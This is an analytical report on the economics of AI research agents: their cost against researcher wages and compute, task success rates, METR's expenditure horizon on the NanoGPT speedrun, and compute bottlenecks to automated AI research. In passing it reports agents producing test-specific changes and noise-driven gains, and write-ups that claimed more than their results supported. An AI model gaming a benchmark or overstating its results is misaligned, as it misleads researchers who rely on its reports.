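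| Assumption | Average per researcher per day | Yearly bill for 1,000 researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses the median amount | $2,400 | $0.6 billion |
| Lowest average that fits both figures | $3,260 | $0.8 billion |
| Lognormal distribution | $11,400 | $2.8 billion |

The $2.8 billion estimate depends heavily on a few very heavy users whose spending OpenAI has not published, so it could easily be off by a factor of two. If the daily figures include weekends, every bill in the table rises by nearly half.

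At these prices, agents already cost more than a junior researcher's salary. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do, assumes a junior researcher earns $150 an hour, or about $300,000 a year. A thousand such researchers would cost $300 million a year, half the lowest bill in the table. The research firm Gartner projects that token costs could exceed the average developer's salary by 2028, ITPro reports. The median OpenAI researcher's daily token costs passed METR's assumed wage of $1,200 a day in September.

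But frontier labs pay most of their researchers far more than that. OpenAI's stock pay came to $2.6 billion in the third quarter. Even if the company had 10,000 employees, each would get about $1 million a year at that rate. Adding $300,000 in salary, 1,000 researchers would cost $1.3 billion a year, which is more than the two lower estimates for agents and less than half the highest.

The agents' share of the compute bill is smaller. At $2.8 billion, they would account for about 11% of the roughly $25 billion that OpenAI projected for research compute in 2026. The true share is probably lower, though The Rundown AI points out that OpenAI hasn't disclosed what the agents cost to run. If OpenAI's serving costs were 15 cents per dollar of sales, as Anthropic's are, $2.8 billion of agent use would cost it about $430 million, less than 2% of its projected spending on research compute.

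The list price is the better measure of what an agent costs when customers are waiting for chips, as Anthropic's customers were for much of 2026. Agents cost little more than electricity when they run on chips that would otherwise sit idle.

At recent growth rates, paying the lower of the two prices would delay the rise in a lab's costs by only a few months. If use kept growing by 60% a month, $2.8 billion a year at list prices would reach $25 billion in less than five months. At 15% of list prices, it would take almost nine. So by the middle of 2027, growth in agent use will have to slow sharply, agents will have to become much cheaper to run, or agents will take over most of the compute that researchers now use for experiments.

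OpenAI's figures have other weaknesses. They cover most but not all of its agent use, and "researcher" means anyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure. A lab made up only of scientists might use agents much more or much less per person. An agent-workday measures only how long an agent runs, so eight hours on a hopeless idea count the same as eight hours fixing a serious bug.

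Dividing the lowest possible average, $3,260 a day, by 46 hours gives a list price of at least $70 for each hour an agent runs. That is nearly half of METR's wage for a junior researcher, so an agent's hourly cost is not negligible. Agents are good value only if they get more done in an hour than a person would, or do work that nobody would otherwise have had time for.

### How many agents the chips could run

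The world won't soon run out of chips for research agents. At OpenAI's October rate, 1,000 researchers keep about 1,900 agents running on average. Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could support 33 to 171 million agents. Even the low end could support more than 17 million researchers at OpenAI's rate.

A lab that wanted to run a million automated researchers would reach the limits of its budget long before it reached the limits of the world's memory supply. At $70 an hour, a million agents running day and night would cost about $610 billion a year. At 15% of that price, they would still cost about $92 billion, nearly twice OpenAI's compute budget for 2026. The lab would also have to take the memory from other uses, because Epoch AI's estimate includes chips that now serve customers and run experiments.

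### Success rates and the cost of a finished task

How much a lab should pay for agents depends on how often they finish the job. OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, without any help. In March they completed 23%. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The success rates for particular kinds of work vary even more:

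| Kind of task | Estimated success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

In broader categories, TechRadar reports success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

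Part of the rise in the success rate since March may have come from researchers learning which tasks suit agents and no longer delegating the others, rather than from better models. The rise could also understate how much the models improved, because OpenAI found that people delegated longer and higher-level work as the year went on.

In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People had stepped in at least once in more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully over the previous six months.

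The agent itself accounts for a small part of the cost of such a task. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, calculates that frontier models cost about 3% as much as a person on tasks that the models complete half the time. The cost per task has risen, mainly because models now complete longer tasks, which would also cost more in human labour. Redwood Research found no sign that cost is rising faster than task length, which would erode the agents' price advantage. It concluded that cost is not a further obstacle once a model can do the work.

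But someone still has to check the result. Suppose a task would take a person six hours, which costs $900 at $150 an hour. An agent attempts it for $27, which is 3% of that, and a researcher spends an hour checking the work, for another $150. If the agent has failed, the researcher does the whole task by hand. The expected cost is then:

$27 + $150 + (chance of failure × $900)

With a success rate of 79%, this comes to $366, a saving of 59%. At 35% it is $762, a saving of 15%, and at 25% there is almost no saving. Below about 20%, using the agent costs more than not using it. Checking the agent's work costs more than five times as much as running the agent, so an agent that is more reliable, or whose mistakes are easier to spot, would be worth much more to the lab than a cheaper one.

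Checking an agent's work can take longer than an hour. TechRadar reports that work that appears finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of time to correct. Even so, in one survey of OpenAI researchers, 27 of 28 preferred working with the newest internal model to working with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).

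### The budget at which people become better value

Most of these tasks are only steps towards a discovery, and a lab can complete thousands of them without finding a better way to train a model. In July 2026, METR proposed a measure called the expenditure horizon, which also includes the cost of failures. It is the budget at which an agent achieves the same improvement as people would with the same money. The agent is better value than people below that budget and worse value above it.

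The measure relies on a pattern that METR and others have seen in several tests, in which agents make quick progress at first and then slow down, while people keep going. If people pay a steady price for each 1% of improvement, the horizon is the budget that satisfies:

agent's improvement in % = budget ÷ human cost per 1%

A test with one fixed budget can miss this crossover. In another July note, METR (2026) explains that such a test is informative enough if scores level off at a low cost, but much less informative if they keep rising as the agent spends more.

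METR applied the measure to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set level of quality as fast as possible on eight H100 GPUs. The model has 124 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Since May 2024, contestants have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two.

To estimate what progress costs when people do the work, METR interviewed two of the most productive contestants. They estimated that six of their improvements, which together made training 9.8% faster, had taken about 140 hours, or about 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had a language model estimate the hours behind every improvement from the code and the discussion around it. After correcting for the model's tendency to guess too low, METR arrived at about 16 hours for each 1%. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

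METR then gave six models up to $10,000 and five days each to improve on a record of 85.56 seconds from March 2026. They could use 32 H100s at any time. In most runs, 70 to 90% of the money went to experiments and the rest to the models' thinking and coding.

Many of the gains were not real. Training times vary slightly from run to run, so an agent that tries hundreds of versions will find some that look faster by luck. When METR re-tested the solutions, the apparent progress of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared, so their horizons were zero. The other four models had horizons of $600 to $3,300. METR also asked the contest's maintainer which changes would be worth adopting. The table shows the results for the two best models.

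| | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in speed after re-testing | about 1.5% | about 1% |
| Share of that gain worth keeping | about 60% | about 50% |
| Horizon if a 1% gain costs people $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| Horizon if it costs people $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| Horizon if it costs people $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

If Opus 4.8 used its whole $10,000 budget, each 1% gain in training speed cost about $6,700, or about $11,000 counting only the gains worth keeping. Human researchers would have spent $2,500 per 1%, so the same $10,000 would have let them make training about 4% faster.

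The maintainer rejected changes that worked only for this exact test, such as one that stopped updating part of the model once it had nearly reached the target. Most of the other changes were small adjustments to settings. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 versions, many of them different combinations of the same few settings. It also studied how long each step took and found a better way to load training data, which the maintainer called the "coolest one" of the batch.

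METR compares the pattern to picking apples. An agent quickly picks the apples it can reach, but the rest are too high, so paying for another run mostly sends it back to branches it has already picked. People are slower but can reach higher. An agent can therefore be cheap per task but expensive per discovery. If GPT-5.5 used its full budget, each of its 650 versions cost about $15 on average, but together they produced a gain worth keeping of only about half a percent.

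### How far to trust the horizon

Raising the assumed cost of human work tenfold, from $1,000 to $10,000 for each 1%, increases Opus 4.8's horizon 120-fold. At $1,000, people overtake the agent almost immediately.

METR's $2,500 estimate of the human cost may well be too low. It leaves out about 500 hours that one contestant METR interviewed spent over the year thinking and chatting about ideas. Spread over that person's 18 records, this adds 28 hours to each, more than the 24 hours that the improvements took on average. Counting this time would roughly double the human cost and make the agents look considerably better. The estimate also leaves out the work behind research papers that contestants drew on, although the agents benefited from much of the same literature.

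METR ignores the compute that human contestants used, but it was a minor expense. The two contestants each spent $3,000 to $4,000 on it across all their records, or roughly $300 per record. One of them told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute."

Running experiments more efficiently would save an agent money, but it wouldn't have raised Opus 4.8's horizon much. Opus 4.8 found improvements of about 1.5%, which people could have found for $3,750. Even if it had found them at no cost, its horizon would have risen only from $3,300 to $3,750, so raising it much further would require better ideas.

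The agents started at a disadvantage, because other AI models had already contributed to the March record and may have taken some of the easy gains. On the other hand, the contest suits agents better than most research does, because it has a single clear measure of success and a trial takes less than two minutes. Training a small model on eight chips also differs greatly from training a frontier model, as METR (2026) cautioned in an earlier study of the contest.

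The models are also out of date, and The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* notes that the newest generation could change the results. The horizon rose from zero to $3,300 between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.8, so the July figures are a poor guide to what the best agents can do in December. They are better evidence that the cost of progress depends on whether an agent keeps finding new kinds of improvement.

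### Tests with less well-defined goals

Speeding up existing code is easier to specify than inventing a new method. In Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents had never seen it, so they couldn't recall it.

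GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, despite thousands of dollars of experiments. Their write-ups claimed more than the results supported, so a lab would also have had to pay someone to check them. Two newer models did better but still didn't fully solve the task. They had already been exposed to the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of whether they could have invented it.

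This test doesn't give an expenditure horizon, because that would require knowing what the human method cost to develop, including the ideas its inventors tried and abandoned. If three people spent six months on it, their wages alone would be $450,000 at METR's rate. A few thousand dollars for 15% of the gain might look cheap by comparison, but a lab can't get the whole gain by running the agent seven times if it finds the same 15% every time. A method that gives 15% of the gain may also be worth nothing once a better one is available.

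In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions that human researchers had already studied in unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but those researchers rejected both resulting papers. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) calls this approach a "shadow evaluation" and describes it as part of a Princeton project whose members recorded their predictions before the runs.

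Unpublished questions are a good way to keep agents from copying the answer. The authors know exactly where the difficulties are, but they may judge an approach that differs from their own too harshly. Two papers are also too few to show how often agents fail. But as in Epoch AI's result, the agents could do the technical work but couldn't turn it into research that experts accepted.

Automated reviewers could make this judgement much cheaper, but they aren't reliable enough yet. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), which studied papers that agents wrote from start to finish, concludes that an AI reviewer's scores can't be trusted on their own, and that a lack of compute did not hold the agents back.

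OpenAI's account of its own models supports the view that people still supply most of the important ideas. Infobae reports that OpenAI researchers credited people with all the central ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, researchers who work on pretraining, the main stage of training, said they had developed some ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and one credited Codex with key insights. These are the recollections of a few people, who may find it hard to say afterwards whose idea something was. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas for long.

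### Why a team can do better than either

A lab can use both agents and people, letting agents find the cheap improvements and then paying people for the rest. Suppose an agent finds a 1% improvement for its first $500, another 0.3% for the next $1,000, and nothing after that, while people charge $2,500 for each 1%.

The first $500 spent on the agent buys a gain that people would have charged $2,500 for, but the next $1,000 buys only 0.3%, which people could have found for $750. The lab should therefore stop the agent after $500, having saved $2,000. The agent alone would never reach a total improvement of 4%. People alone would reach it for $10,000, and the agent followed by people would reach it for $8,000.

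In this example, the expenditure horizon is $3,250, which is what it would cost to achieve the agent's total gain of 1.3% with human labour. A lab that used the horizon as a spending target would keep the agent running long after it had stopped being good value. METR therefore also suggests measuring the cost saving, which is $2,000 here, although it finds the horizon easier to estimate from real data.

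People and agents can also work together on the same idea. One OpenAI researcher told the company that a person came up with the main idea behind an improvement, but the idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Neither an agent-only test nor a human-only estimate would measure that success correctly.

How much a team gains from using agents depends on how its researchers spend their time. In one NanoGPT record, the contestant spent about 20 of 25 hours looking for a promising idea and only three to five tuning it. An agent that did all the tuning would have saved at most a fifth of the time. For another record, a contestant spent about three days trying some 30 ideas, most of which failed. Agents could have tried many of them at once, leaving the person to choose the ideas and interpret the results.

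For a lab, comparing an agent's cost with compute spending matters more than comparing it with wages. If 1,000 researchers share $25 billion of research compute a year, each directs about $100,000 of it every working day. Spending $11,400 a day on agents, even at list prices, pays for itself if it makes that compute about 11% more productive. Replacing a researcher paid $1.3 million a year with another agent would save perhaps $5,200 a day in pay, but the lab would lose money if the agent's poorer judgement wasted even 6% of the compute.

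METR cites a 2025 study by Becker and colleagues as evidence that people can do worse with AI assistance than without it. People working with agents do better only if they know when to hand over a task and when to stop an agent that isn't making progress, and they have to relearn this with every new model.

The advantage of a human team may also be temporary. An expenditure horizon exists only because agents' progress slows faster than people's. If that stopped being true, agents would be better value at every budget. METR notes that if this happened across all of frontier AI development, it would meet many definitions of automated AI research.

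## What the experiments cost, and whether more thinking can replace them

Even an agent with excellent ideas needs chips to test them. A trial in the NanoGPT contest costs about 60 cents at 2026 rents, but a test 1% the size of a $500 million training run costs $5 million. If most useful ideas need tests of that size, a lab gains much less from adding agents.

Researchers run large tests because small ones can mislead them. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), a set of interviews, gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. The method works on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not improve the much smaller GPT-1 or GPT-2, so a lab that had tried it only on the smaller models might have dropped it.

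Suppose a lab called Dogwood has $100 million a year for large tests, enough for 20, and one in ten tested ideas works. Dogwood finds two improvements a year. Agents that supply ten times as many ideas of the same quality don't raise that number, because Dogwood can still test only 20. If the agents pick better ideas, so that one in five works, Dogwood finds four improvements. If the success rate stays at one in ten but the agents can learn as much from tests a tenth of the size, Dogwood can run 200 tests and find 20 improvements.

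Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* goes too far in concluding from this limit that a lab should run no copies of an automated researcher whose ideas are no better than the best human's. Such a researcher can still save compute on other people's ideas, for instance by catching a bug before a run starts or stopping a failed run early.

### The elasticity of substitution

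The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to researchers' time, a lab that minimizes its costs will use about σ% more compute per researcher. Compute and labour are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

The usual formula assumes that σ is the same whatever mix of inputs the lab uses:

research output = (a × Cᵏ + (1 − a) × Lᵏ)¹ᐟᵏ, where k = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

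Here C is compute for experiments and L is research labour, human or automated, both set to 1 at the start. The weight a, between 0 and 1, measures how much compute matters at the start. When σ is 1, the formula becomes Cᵃ × L¹⁻ᵃ.

With an elasticity of 0.7, k is about −0.43. If labour grows without limit while compute stays at 1, Lᵏ shrinks to zero. With equal weights, that leaves 0.5 inside the brackets, and 0.5 to the power of 1 ÷ −0.43 is about 5. An unlimited supply of researchers would therefore raise output only about fivefold. The table shows output for other elasticities, with the same weights and fixed compute.

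| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 900 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 30 | no ceiling |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | 300 | no ceiling |

The elasticity of substitution between labour and compute matters little until labour has grown a lot. With ten times the labour, an elasticity of 1 gives only about a third more output than an elasticity of 0.7, but with 900 times the labour it gives nearly seven times as much.

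The ceiling also depends on compute's weight. At an elasticity of 0.7, the ceiling is 5 with a weight of 0.5, 2.3 with a weight of 0.7, and about 17 with a weight of 0.3. OpenAI probably spends more on research compute than on its staff, which suggests a weight above 0.5 if it divides its budget sensibly.

### Two estimates from the labs' own choices

The elasticity of 0.7 comes from a 2014 study of American manufacturing by Oberfield and Raval. Epoch AI used it to argue that a shortage of compute would soon stop AI from speeding up its own development, but nobody had measured the elasticity at an AI lab. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure it with 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

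They assumed that each lab chose the cheapest mix of compute and people for the research it wanted to do. They could then estimate the elasticity from how the mix changed as prices changed. If wages double relative to the price of compute, a lab with an elasticity of 1 will use twice as much compute per employee, while a lab with an elasticity of zero will keep the same mix.

Whitfill and Wu fitted two models to the same data. The baseline model counts all research compute, measured in operations, and gives an elasticity of 2.58, which implies that labour can easily replace compute. The "frontier experiments" model instead counts how many experiments near the size of a frontier training run the lab could run. It gives an elasticity of −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the true value is zero, more researchers would achieve nothing without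 more frontier-sized experiments.

Random error can't explain the gap between the baseline and the frontier model. Their 95% ranges don't overlap even with the wider of the paper's two error estimates, which allows for doubts about the data. The range is about 1.3 to 3.9 for the baseline and at most 0.7 for the frontier model. The answer depends on what a lab gets from the research compute it buys.

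A made-up example shows why. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, frontier training runs become 100 times larger, and a lab responds by using 100 times as much research compute per employee. In the baseline model, a tenfold fall in the relative price of compute led to a hundredfold rise in compute per employee, so the elasticity is 2. In the frontier model, an experiment of frontier size now costs ten times as much relative to wages, but the lab still runs as many per employee as before, so the elasticity is zero.

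One statistical argument supports the frontier model. If raw compute were the right input, adjusting for the size of training runs shouldn't change the estimate, but the adjustment moves it from 2.58 to −0.10. This doesn't prove the frontier model right, because both models could be wrong.

The data are weakest on research compute, which is where the models differ most. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for it, so they took one press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024 and assumed that every lab in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training. In the baseline model, a constant error in that fraction would not bias the estimate. But a fixed fraction also keeps the number of frontier-sized experiments constant, so the data can't show whether labs ran more or fewer of them as prices changed. The near-zero elasticity therefore depends partly on the assumed fraction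 being fixed.

The fraction may also be very inaccurate. Denain and Wu's estimate implies that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research compute in 2024 as on final training runs. The training figure in the press report probably included many experiments.

The other figures also involve guesswork. The headcounts include product and operations staff. Some of the wages come from DeepMind's and OpenAI's accounts, and the rest from sources such as job advertisements and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu priced compute at cloud rental rates for the chips each lab was probably using at the time.

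They also re-ran both models with different data and methods:

| Change | Baseline model | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Only 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Local wages used to correct for two-way effects between prices and spending | 2.77 | 0.13 |
| Different method of pricing compute | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The frontier estimate stays near or below zero throughout. Whitfill and Wu call the baseline results qualitatively similar too, but an elasticity of 0.89 means compute and labour are complements, and at equal weights it limits the gain from adding labour alone to roughly 300-fold. The 2020 estimate is too imprecise to rule out complements. The evidence that labour can easily replace compute is therefore weaker than the estimate of 2.58 suggests.

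Researchers have not yet improved on these estimates. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) still cites Whitfill and Wu when it lists experimental compute as a possible bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models only the compute that runs automated researchers and leaves experiments to future work.

### Why the limit may be softer

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) makes the most detailed case against a tight limit. A software intelligence explosion is AI improving its own algorithms faster and faster without more hardware. Economists' estimates for other industries correspond to elasticities of about 0.45 to 0.87, which would cap progress at between 2 and 100 times today's pace. Forethought thinks the elasticity for AI research is most likely between 0.83 and 1.

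Part of the case is that factory data are a poor guide to AI. The estimates typically come from places where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, whereas automated research could multiply labour thousands of times. They also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. Forethought cites a survey of eight AI researchers whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a lab were as good as its best. Elasticities also tend to be higher over longer periods, because firms reorganise around whichever input has become plentiful. This may take a factory years, but Forethought thinks fast-thinking AI could reorganise a lab in days or weeks.

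These are good reasons to distrust 0.7, but not all of them suggest that the true value is higher. An untested extrapolation could be wrong in either direction, and agents that redesign a lab's research in a week may still have to wait a month for a training run to test the new design.

A stronger argument is that the supply of experiments can grow even if the supply of chips is fixed. When algorithmic efficiency doubles, a lab can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips. The usual reply is that the experiments that matter are those near the frontier. If better algorithms make frontier models more capable without making their training runs smaller, the lab can't run any more experiments at 1% of the size of a frontier run than it could before.

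Past growth in compute helps to distinguish these views. The formula caps the gains from extra compute as well as from extra labour. At an elasticity of 0.7 and equal weights, a fixed group of researchers could never get more than a fivefold gain from extra compute. But the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold from 2012 to 2018, far faster than any lab could hire, and labs have continued to find more compute worth buying. This is hard to reconcile with a low elasticity for raw compute. It fits much better with a low elasticity for frontier experiments, because labs had to buy more compute just to keep running the same number of them.

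Forethought replies that the number of near-frontier experiments the whole world could run has fallen over the past decade, because the largest runs grew faster than the world's supply of compute. If such experiments were essential, it argues, algorithmic progress should have slowed. But the worldwide count may not be the right measure, since a lab that multiplies both its final run and its experimental budget by 100 can run as many near-frontier tests as before. The number of AI researchers also grew, and their work may have masked the effect of a growing shortage of experiments. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that existing estimates of the returns to research effort come from years when compute was growing rapidly, so it is hard to tell how much of the progress came from research.

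Forethought's other main argument is that the low ceilings are implausible. With an elasticity of 0.7, trillions of superintelligent researchers could speed up today's algorithmic progress only five- or sixfold. Forethought considers any ceiling below tenfold implausible, because such researchers could shrink experiments, design them better, stop bad ones early and improve every part of the software. It adds that one route to better AI that avoids large experiments would be enough. This is a judgement about hypothetical researchers, and Forethought acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

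Forethought estimates a 10 to 40% chance that algorithmic efficiency will improve 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware. It expects bottlenecks to matter little while AI supplies 10 to 1,000 times as much research labour as people do, because elasticities of 0.83 and 1 give similar results in that range. The results are similar at the lower end of the range, but in the table above, 900 times the labour gives three times as much output with an elasticity of 1 as with 0.83.

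### What researchers expect

In March 2024, Forethought asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to imagine that 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, replaced every employee, giving 900 times the labour. In this scenario, compute for experiments would keep growing at its recent rate, and the copies would run on extra chips.

Most of the researchers said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run. The table gives each researcher's estimates of how quickly progress would come, and of how much faster experiments would be if the copies ran them at a smaller scale wherever possible.

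| Researcher | Normal progress and the time it would take | Overall speed-up | Gain from smaller experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years in 2, 30 years in 10 | 1.5 to 3 times | 5% |
| 2 | 5 years in 1.5 | 3.3 times | more than from removing all bugs (1.5 to 2 times) |
| 3 | 60 years in 3 | 20 times | 10 times |
| 4 | 3 years in 0.3, 10 years in 3 or 4 | 10 times, then about 3 | "massively speeds things up" |
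| 5 | 3 years in 1, 10 years in 1 or 2 | 3 times, then 5 to 10 | 15 to 20% |

Forethought summarises the range as 2 to 20 times. With equal weights, the formula gives a 2-times speed-up at an elasticity of about 0.5 and a 20-times speed-up at about 0.93, so these researchers don't settle the argument between Forethought and the sceptics either. Researchers 1 and 3, who are furthest apart on the speed-up, also disagree most about smaller experiments.

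The scenario makes automation look somewhat better than it would be, because real agents would run on chips that experiments could use. It also understates the effect on algorithms. Part of normal progress comes from larger training runs, which the copies couldn't speed up, so algorithmic progress would have to speed up by more than total progress. Forethought found the five researchers through its own contacts and thinks they represent people who expect fast progress. All five were guessing about agents far better than any that existed in 2024.

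For its November 2026 report, OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, 101 people took part.

These answers give a rough estimate of how much the agents raise output. If the elasticity is 1 and agents simply multiply a team's output, the two answers are consistent when compute has a weight of 0.59 and agents raise output by about 23%. If the elasticity were zero and compute were the scarce input, losing 30% of it would cut output by 30%, and coding agents could not make up for the loss. The survey is therefore evidence against the most pessimistic reading of Whitfill and Wu, at least for the amounts of labour and compute OpenAI has today.

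It is weak evidence about anything further off. Nobody had to give up the chips, and a team could get through three months on small experiments but need large ones later. People may also value agents for making work faster or more pleasant even when the results are no better. When METR (2026) surveyed AI users, it asked about the value of their work separately from its speed for a similar reason.

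On 7 August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. According to OpenAI, the compute used for reinforcement-learning experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59% the following week, but experiments on other models took up about 85% of the freed compute. Its researchers evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting to run, though OpenAI's figures don't show whether they learned as much from those.

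The same September report calls compute a "gating factor" that may matter more as agents remove other obstacles. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI's compute had also grown, so the record can't be attributed to agents alone.

### Which research is cheap to test

A single elasticity for all AI research hides large differences between projects. The NanoGPT contestant who told METR that ideas were the bottleneck, not compute, could run a trial for only 60 cents. Someone developing a new method for training frontier models might well say that compute is the bottleneck.

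Agents can help most with research that is cheap to test. Work on prompts and on scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and plan its steps, is usually cheap to test because it doesn't require training a new model. Fine-tuning, a short round of extra training on a finished model, also takes little compute. One of Forethought's interviewees thought that a shortage of skilled people limited fine-tuning more than a shortage of chips did. Programmers can test whether new code runs a model faster by timing it, and check that the answers haven't changed. Small training experiments are cheap too, since writing the code often costs more than running it.

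Testing changes to a model's architecture, training data or optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the model during training) takes an intermediate amount of compute. A lab can try them on small models first, but needs larger runs to confirm that a gain holds at scale. Ideas that work only on large or already capable models take the most compute to test. Labs usually remove bugs at a small scale before starting a large run, so perfect code would save less compute in large runs than one might expect.

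Some research, such as robotics, protein folding and fusion reactor control, needs data from the physical world as well as compute. That data may be slow to collect no matter how many AI agents are available. One interviewee thought the best use of abundant AI labour in these fields would be to build laboratories that give faster feedback.

So far, agents have tended to run more experiments where people would think harder. In METR's test, the agents spent most of their money on experiments, while the human contestants spent very little on compute. Better planning would save the most compute, but TechRadar reports that OpenAI's agents still struggle to plan experiments. Infobae adds that researchers check the agents' output closely before scaling it up.

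Preparation by agents would also be cheap compared with a large test. At $70 an hour, an agent that spends a week working around the clock on a $5 million test costs about $12,000. That is worth paying if the agent makes the test about 0.25% cheaper, or raises the chance of a useful result by enough to be worth $12,000. A lab with few chips for large tests could therefore still use many agents to prepare each test, until another week of preparation no longer improved it.

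## How compute spending and automated research affect each other

If research depends on experiments that require more chips, a lab that slows its spending also slows the improvement of the agents it hopes will take over research. But good agents might find algorithms that use each chip more efficiently, and the lab could then keep improving its models on a smaller budget.

### What slower compute growth does to automation

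*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much a slowdown in compute growth would delay more capable agents. It measures capability by METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months, and OpenAI's research compute also grew at a steady rate.

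Two trends can rise together without one causing the other, so the paper adds a theory. A model's time horizon depends on its training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Efficiency improves only through experiments, and each improvement makes the next one harder to find, so steady progress requires ever more experimental compute. With the paper's estimates, this gives:

growth of time horizon = 0.45 × (growth of training compute + 0.95 × growth of experimental compute)

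If both kinds of compute quadruple in a year, the horizon becomes about 3.4 times as long, which means it doubles roughly every seven months. If spending stops growing and cheaper chips raise compute only 1.4-fold a year, the horizon takes about 28 months to double.

The 0.45 figure comes from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families, in which models of different sizes use nearly the same algorithms. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the families, or 95% after correcting for how much data each model was trained on. Two families are limited evidence, and the line flattened slightly for the largest models. If that flattening is real, models would become able to do week-long tasks seven years late instead of two.

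The paper's forecast uses OpenAI's spending plans from September 2025, under which compute growth stays near its past rate until 2028 and then slows. Models would complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and with 80% reliability seven years later than the simple trend suggests. The second delay is longer because models reach 80% reliability later, so more of the remaining doublings fall in the slow years. At the rates above, each of those doublings adds 21 months.

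The theory doesn't include research labour, human or artificial, so adding a million excellent research agents would not change the algorithmic progress it predicts. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out a software-only acceleration. The delays they project therefore assume that compute is the bottleneck, and can't be used to test whether it is.

In an appendix, the paper adds human researchers to its model and gives them two-thirds of the weight in finding better algorithms. Halving the growth of compute then slows the horizon's growth by about 45%, compared with 50% without them. The difference is small because the paper assumes that staff grow only 1.6-fold a year. AI agents could multiply much faster. With the same weights, effective research labour would have to grow about 6.7-fold a year to fully offset a fall in compute growth from fourfold to twofold.

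OpenAI's agent-workdays per researcher grew faster than that, rising elevenfold from May to October 2026. But its researchers' answers suggested that agents raised output by only about 23%, so most of those workdays can't have been as productive as a person's. The offset also assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1, which may be too high for research that needs large experiments.

### OpenAI's plans then and now

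The 2025 plans came from an article in The Information whose headline put OpenAI's computing costs at $350 billion. By July 2026, OpenAI was projecting $856 billion for 2026 to 2030. The plans have clearly grown, although the two totals may cover different years and costs.

They still include a slowdown, because OpenAI's projections from early 2026 showed spending on research compute levelling off after 2028. If a dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute each year, OpenAI's research compute would triple every year until 2028 and then grow by a factor of about 1.4 a year, much as the forecast assumed.

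A higher plateau would still shorten the delays. If OpenAI ended up with 2.4 times as much compute in the slow years as it had planned in 2025, the formula would give a time horizon 2.2 times as long. That equals more than two and a half years of progress at the slow rate. The real gain would be smaller, because some of the extra money pays for more expensive memory and chips.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute spending is still growing several-fold a year, so the slowdown has not begun and nobody can yet check the forecast's main claim.

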